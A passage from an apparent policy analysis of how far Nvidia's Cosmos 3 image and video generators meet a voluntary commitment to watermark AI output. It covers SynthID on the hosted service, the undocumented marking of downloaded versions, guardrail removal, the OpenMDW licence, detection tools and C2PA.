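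A removable watermark could satisfy the broader reading, since nobody could have supplied an unremovable one. Nvidia built its prompt filters and face blur into the download's standard software, and states in its documentation that users cannot disable them. A determined user could bypass a watermark added there, just as they could replace the rest of that software, but developers who ran Nvidia's code as supplied would have produced watermarked video.

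## Cosmos 3, checking tools and C2PA in 2026

Nvidia could have built a watermark into its downloadable software when it released Cosmos 3 on 31 May 2026. The new family replaces several specialised models with one that handles text, images, video, sound and action (the movements of a robot or vehicle, written as numbers). Nvidia kept using SynthID on its own servers, but its documentation for the downloads doesn't mention a watermark.

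Cosmos 3 comes in three main sizes, according to NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026): Edge (4 billion parameters), Nano (16 billion) and Super (64 billion). Each has a Reasoner, which answers questions about images and video in text, and a Generator, which produces all other output. The fifth commitment concerns only the Generator.

The Generator's output is good enough that Nvidia could hardly claim the exemption for content people can readily tell from reality. Nvidia's technical report, *Cosmos 3* (2026), gives a version of Super a text-to-image score of 91.36, against 90.85 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image. For text-to-video, Super scores 80.0 and Google's Veo 3.1 scores 79.1. Nvidia ran these comparisons itself and the margins are small, but the results put Cosmos 3 level with leading commercial generators of the time.

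### Where Nvidia applies the watermark

In its *Models* listing, Nvidia tags Cosmos 3 Nano as both "Downloadable" and "Free Endpoint", and promises "visual SynthID watermarking" in a single description below the tags. This is confusing, because a reader could easily conclude that the downloaded version adds the watermark too.

NVIDIA's *cosmos3-nano* page is more precise, attributing the mandatory watermark to "this hosted generator". NVIDIA's *cosmos3-nano* system card likewise ties it to the preview service that Nvidia runs. The watermark covers still images as well as video, which goes further than the 2025 announcements. Lists of robot movements have no visual watermark, but nobody could mistake them for a recording.

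The hosted service can also extend or restyle existing footage. The result carries SynthID even if the user started with a real recording, so a positive test shows that the clip passed through a system that uses SynthID, not that the whole scene is invented.

Nano was the only Cosmos 3 generator on Nvidia's list of hosted models in August 2026. Super, the larger and generally better model, was available to download. Nvidia also named companies such as CoreWeave, Nebius and Microsoft Azure as launch partners for running Cosmos 3, but its statements about SynthID don't cover their services.

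Watermarking is hardest to confirm or rule out in the NIM container, the packaged version that customers run themselves. NVIDIA's *Configuration* guide for version 2.1.0 has separate switches for checking prompts, filtering unsafe frames and blurring faces, but none for a watermark. NVIDIA lists similar safety steps in its introduction to the earlier Cosmos 3 container, but mentions no watermark there or in the release notes for versions 2.0.0 and 2.1.0.

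Nvidia could have built in a watermark that customers can't turn off, so the missing switch doesn't prove that the container lacks one. But Nvidia would probably have mentioned a mandatory watermark in the safety documentation, especially since it advertises the hosted version's watermark prominently. Google would also have reason to keep SynthID's encoder out of software that customers run on their own machines. The container therefore probably doesn't add SynthID. Someone could settle this by generating a clip with the container and running it through a SynthID detector that recognises Cosmos output.

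The evidence on the open weights is stronger. A sample program in NVIDIA's *Cosmos*, the instructions that accompany the code, loads Nano, generates the frames and writes them straight to a video file, with no watermarking step. In the model card, *Cosmos 3* (2026), NVIDIA makes users responsible for adding "guardrails as well as other safety mechanisms". The same page recorded 220,518 downloads of Nano in one month. One developer or automated system may download a model many times, but the figure suggests that the unmarked route is not niche.

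Nvidia also made its other safeguards easier to remove. It wrote that the guardrail on the first Cosmos models "cannot be disabled", but for Cosmos 3 it gives instructions for disabling the guardrail in each of several software packages, in some cases by changing one setting. This turns off both the prompt filter and the face blur. In 2025 the blur made Cosmos a poor tool for impersonating people, so removing it makes the lack of a watermark on downloaded copies more serious.

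Nvidia also gives users less advice about watermarking than it did. In its 2025 system card, it called watermarking "crucial" and encouraged people to use open-source tools for it. The Cosmos 3 model card and the hosted generator's system card contain no such advice. It still appears on Nvidia's *cosmos3-nano-reasoner* page, but the Reasoner produces only text, so there is no video to watermark.

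### Generated sound

Nano and Super can generate a stereo soundtrack for a video, but not sound on its own. Nvidia promised to mark "audio or visual content", so the audio part of its commitment applies to Cosmos for the first time.

The hosted Nano service has no sound mode, so it apparently generates no soundtrack for Nvidia to mark. Nvidia describes its watermark as visual. Nvidia's instructions for the first Cosmos 3 container explicitly exclude sound, and the release notes for its successor list image, video and action generation but not sound.

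Developers can generate sound by running the open weights with other software, and Nvidia documents no audio watermark for that route. A watermark in the picture wouldn't be enough, because anyone can post a soundtrack without its video. A fake recording of an explosion or a factory alarm could mislead people on its own. Google has a version of SynthID for audio, but Nvidia's descriptions of Cosmos 3 mention only the visual version.

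| How someone runs Cosmos 3 | Images and video | Generated sound | Main terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano on Nvidia's servers | Mandatory SynthID | No sound mode | Nvidia's API trial terms |
| NIM container on the customer's machines | No watermark documented | No sound mode documented | Nvidia's software terms for the container, OpenMDW-1.1 for the model |
| Open weights with other software | No watermark documented | Available with video, no watermark documented | OpenMDW-1.1 |

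### What the new licence leaves out

Nvidia changed the licence at the same time. Three days before the release, the Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that supports open-source software, published OpenMDW-1.1, a licence for AI models. The foundation announced that Nvidia would use it for future Cosmos models.

Nvidia's pages don't all reflect the change. Its *Supported Models* page lists the Cosmos containers, including the Cosmos 3 generator, under the older NVIDIA Open Model License. The Reasoner's system card also applies the older licence to all Cosmos models and includes a warning that users who bypass a guardrail automatically lose their rights. However, the Reasoner's model card lists OpenMDW as the licence.

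Cosmos 3 is almost certainly licensed under OpenMDW. Nvidia names that licence in the code repository, on the open model's card and in the technical report. According to NVIDIA's *Cosmos3 NIM* (2026) page, Nvidia's software agreement covers the current container's packaging, and OpenMDW covers the models inside. The pages that contradict this seem to contain text left over from earlier models, which remain under their own licences.

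Dolan (2026) reproduced the short full text of OpenMDW-1.1 in *For Approval*, when he submitted the licence on the Linux Foundation's behalf to the Open Source Initiative, which approves open-source licences. The licence lets people "deal in the Model Materials without restriction", subject to two main conditions. Anyone who redistributes the model must keep the licence and the existing copyright and origin notices with it. Anyone who sues over the model's alleged infringement of a patent or copyright loses their rights under the licence, unless they were sued first.

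The OpenMDW licence has no terms on safeguards. From October 2025, the old licence let users replace a guardrail with a similar one, but under OpenMDW they can remove it without replacing it. This makes little practical difference to watermarking, because the 2025 downloads had no watermark for the old licence to protect. But if Nvidia added one to the Cosmos 3 code, OpenMDW wouldn't require users to keep it on.

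OpenMDW still requires some attribution for the model, but not for what people make with it. A company that retrains Cosmos 3 and publishes the result must pass on Nvidia's notices. A company that sells videos made with Cosmos 3, or runs the model behind a website without distributing it, doesn't have to mention Nvidia. The old licence would have required the website's owner to display "Built on NVIDIA Cosmos". OpenMDW also imposes no "restrictions or obligations" on outputs, so it doesn't stop anyone from stripping a watermark from a video.

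There are reasonable arguments for such a permissive licence. Dolan explains that providers of commercial models have tried to control what people do with outputs, and that researchers without legal training struggled to work out which licences applied to which parts of a model. He also says that OpenMDW meets the Open Source Definition, which requires a licence to allow modified versions. A ban on removing guardrails would be hard to reconcile with that requirement. Nvidia could still have shipped a watermark that was on by default, because this would not have required a licence term.

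### Who can check a Cosmos video

The commitment also calls for tools or APIs that can determine whether content came from the company's system. Nvidia tells users of hosted Nano to keep the original file "when checking provenance", because resizing, re-encoding and other edits may affect detection. The person who made a video can do that, but someone who finds it on social media will rarely have the original. On the page with this advice, Nvidia doesn't name a detector or explain where to find one.

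Google, which controls SynthID, announced a web portal called SynthID Detector in May 2025. The portal accepts images, video, audio and text. Google first opened it to a limited group of testers and invited journalists and researchers to join a waiting list, so the general public couldn't use it at first.

Google brought checking to a much wider audience through its chatbot, the Gemini app. It added image verification in November 2025 and video verification the following month, for files of up to 90 seconds and 100 megabytes. Cosmos clips fit within the length limit, since the longest from hosted Nano has 397 frames and lasts under 17 seconds at the default 24 frames per second.

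Google presented the Gemini check as a way to find out whether its own AI had made or edited a video. With a Cosmos clip, the check may miss Nvidia's watermark if it covers only Google's version, or it may detect SynthID and wrongly attribute the clip to Google AI.

In May 2026 Google announced an API for SynthID checks, along with verification features in Search and Chrome. An API, one of the two forms of tool mentioned in the commitment, could let a video platform test uploads automatically. Checks in a browser or search engine would help people who wouldn't think to upload a suspicious clip to a chatbot. Wider access to a detector doesn't by itself fulfil Nvidia's commitment, because the tool must also accept video, recognise the watermark on Cosmos output and identify Nvidia or the model as the source. Nvidia doesn't promise on its Cosmos 3 pages that any of Google's tools will do this.

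Even if the SynthID payload in a Cosmos video identifies Nvidia, the detector would have to read it and show the result to the user.

Nvidia does supply some detection software. *NIM for Multimodal Safety* (2026), a set of notes on Nvidia's products, tags the company's package of content-moderation models with AI-generated image detection and deepfake detection. These tags suggest forensic classifiers, and the notes don't connect them to SynthID. Such a classifier could warn that a picture is probably artificial, but it doesn't do what Nvidia promised unless it can also trace the picture to Cosmos.

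Nvidia could reasonably rely on Google for this. The commitment doesn't require a company to write its whole detector itself, and a good shared tool would serve the public better than a separate website for each generator. But Nvidia would at least need to direct people to a tool that works on its videos.

### Standards bodies and C2PA

In the older system card text, still on the Reasoner page, Nvidia says it "has worked in consortiums and standards bodies" on common protocols for watermarking synthetic media. It doesn't name these groups or describe a protocol it helped to write. The statement is some evidence of activity, but it is too vague to link the work to C2PA or any other organisation.

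Nvidia's best-known link to Content Credentials predates the White House commitment. In March 2023 it announced a partnership with Adobe to develop generative models, some for Adobe's products and some for Nvidia's Picasso service. The plan included content transparency and Content Credentials. The companies said the technology came from Adobe's Content Authenticity Initiative, which promotes the use of Content Credentials.

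Adobe later attached Content Credentials to images from Firefly, its own image generator. This doesn't show that Picasso's images carried them too, or that the partnership brought the feature to any Nvidia product.

Nvidia describes no such feature for Cosmos 3, and doesn't mention C2PA or Content Credentials on the hosted model's page, in either container's safety documentation or on the open model's card. Membership of C2PA or the Content Authenticity Initiative would be relevant to the promise to work with others, but a company can join either without adding provenance data to anything it makes, so a signed Cosmos file would be far better evidence.

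For comparison, OpenAI combined C2PA data with SynthID in May 2026. The signed C2PA record is more detailed, but the SynthID watermark is more likely to survive a screenshot or an upload.

Suppose someone posts two generated clips, one with C2PA metadata and a SynthID watermark, and a Cosmos clip with only the watermark, which is all Nvidia documents. If the website preserves the metadata, viewers of the first clip can read the name of the company that signed it, while viewers of the Cosmos clip still need a compatible detector to learn anything about its origin. If the website strips the metadata, viewers need a detector for both clips.

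Nvidia could add the second layer to its hosted service fairly easily. Its servers already produce the finished JPEG or MP4, and C2PA supports both formats, so Nvidia could sign each file just before returning it. The signature would identify Nvidia, which would help satisfy the identifier clause without relying on Google's payload.

C2PA may also suit downloaded models better than SynthID does. Nvidia couldn't safely include its own signing key in a public download, because anyone could then sign files in its name. But a carmaker or robotics company running Cosmos could use open-source C2PA software to sign its videos with its own certificate and record the model it used. Users could still skip this step, and a person making a hoax surely would, so it would mainly help honest companies label their work.

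The Cosmos Coalition, which Nvidia launched alongside Cosmos 3, gave it another opportunity for joint work. The founding members include Black Forest Labs, LTX and Runway, all of which develop image or video generators. Nvidia says members contribute models, research and evaluation techniques. A shared method for marking generated video would fit among those activities, but Nvidia doesn't list one.

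That leaves SynthID as the clearest example of cooperation. Google is an industry peer, and Nvidia was the first outside company to use its watermark. Each company that adopts SynthID makes a shared detector more useful, and OpenAI's decision to use it is further evidence that it is becoming common infrastructure. The companies committed to working with peers only "as appropriate", so this integration can plausibly count.

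The collaboration is still a modest contribution. Google designed SynthID and controls access to it, and Nvidia's documented role is to apply it to output from its own service. On a generous reading, this satisfies the part of the promise about industry peers. It doesn't address the part about standards bodies, because adopting a partner's product is different from helping to write a standard that any company can implement.
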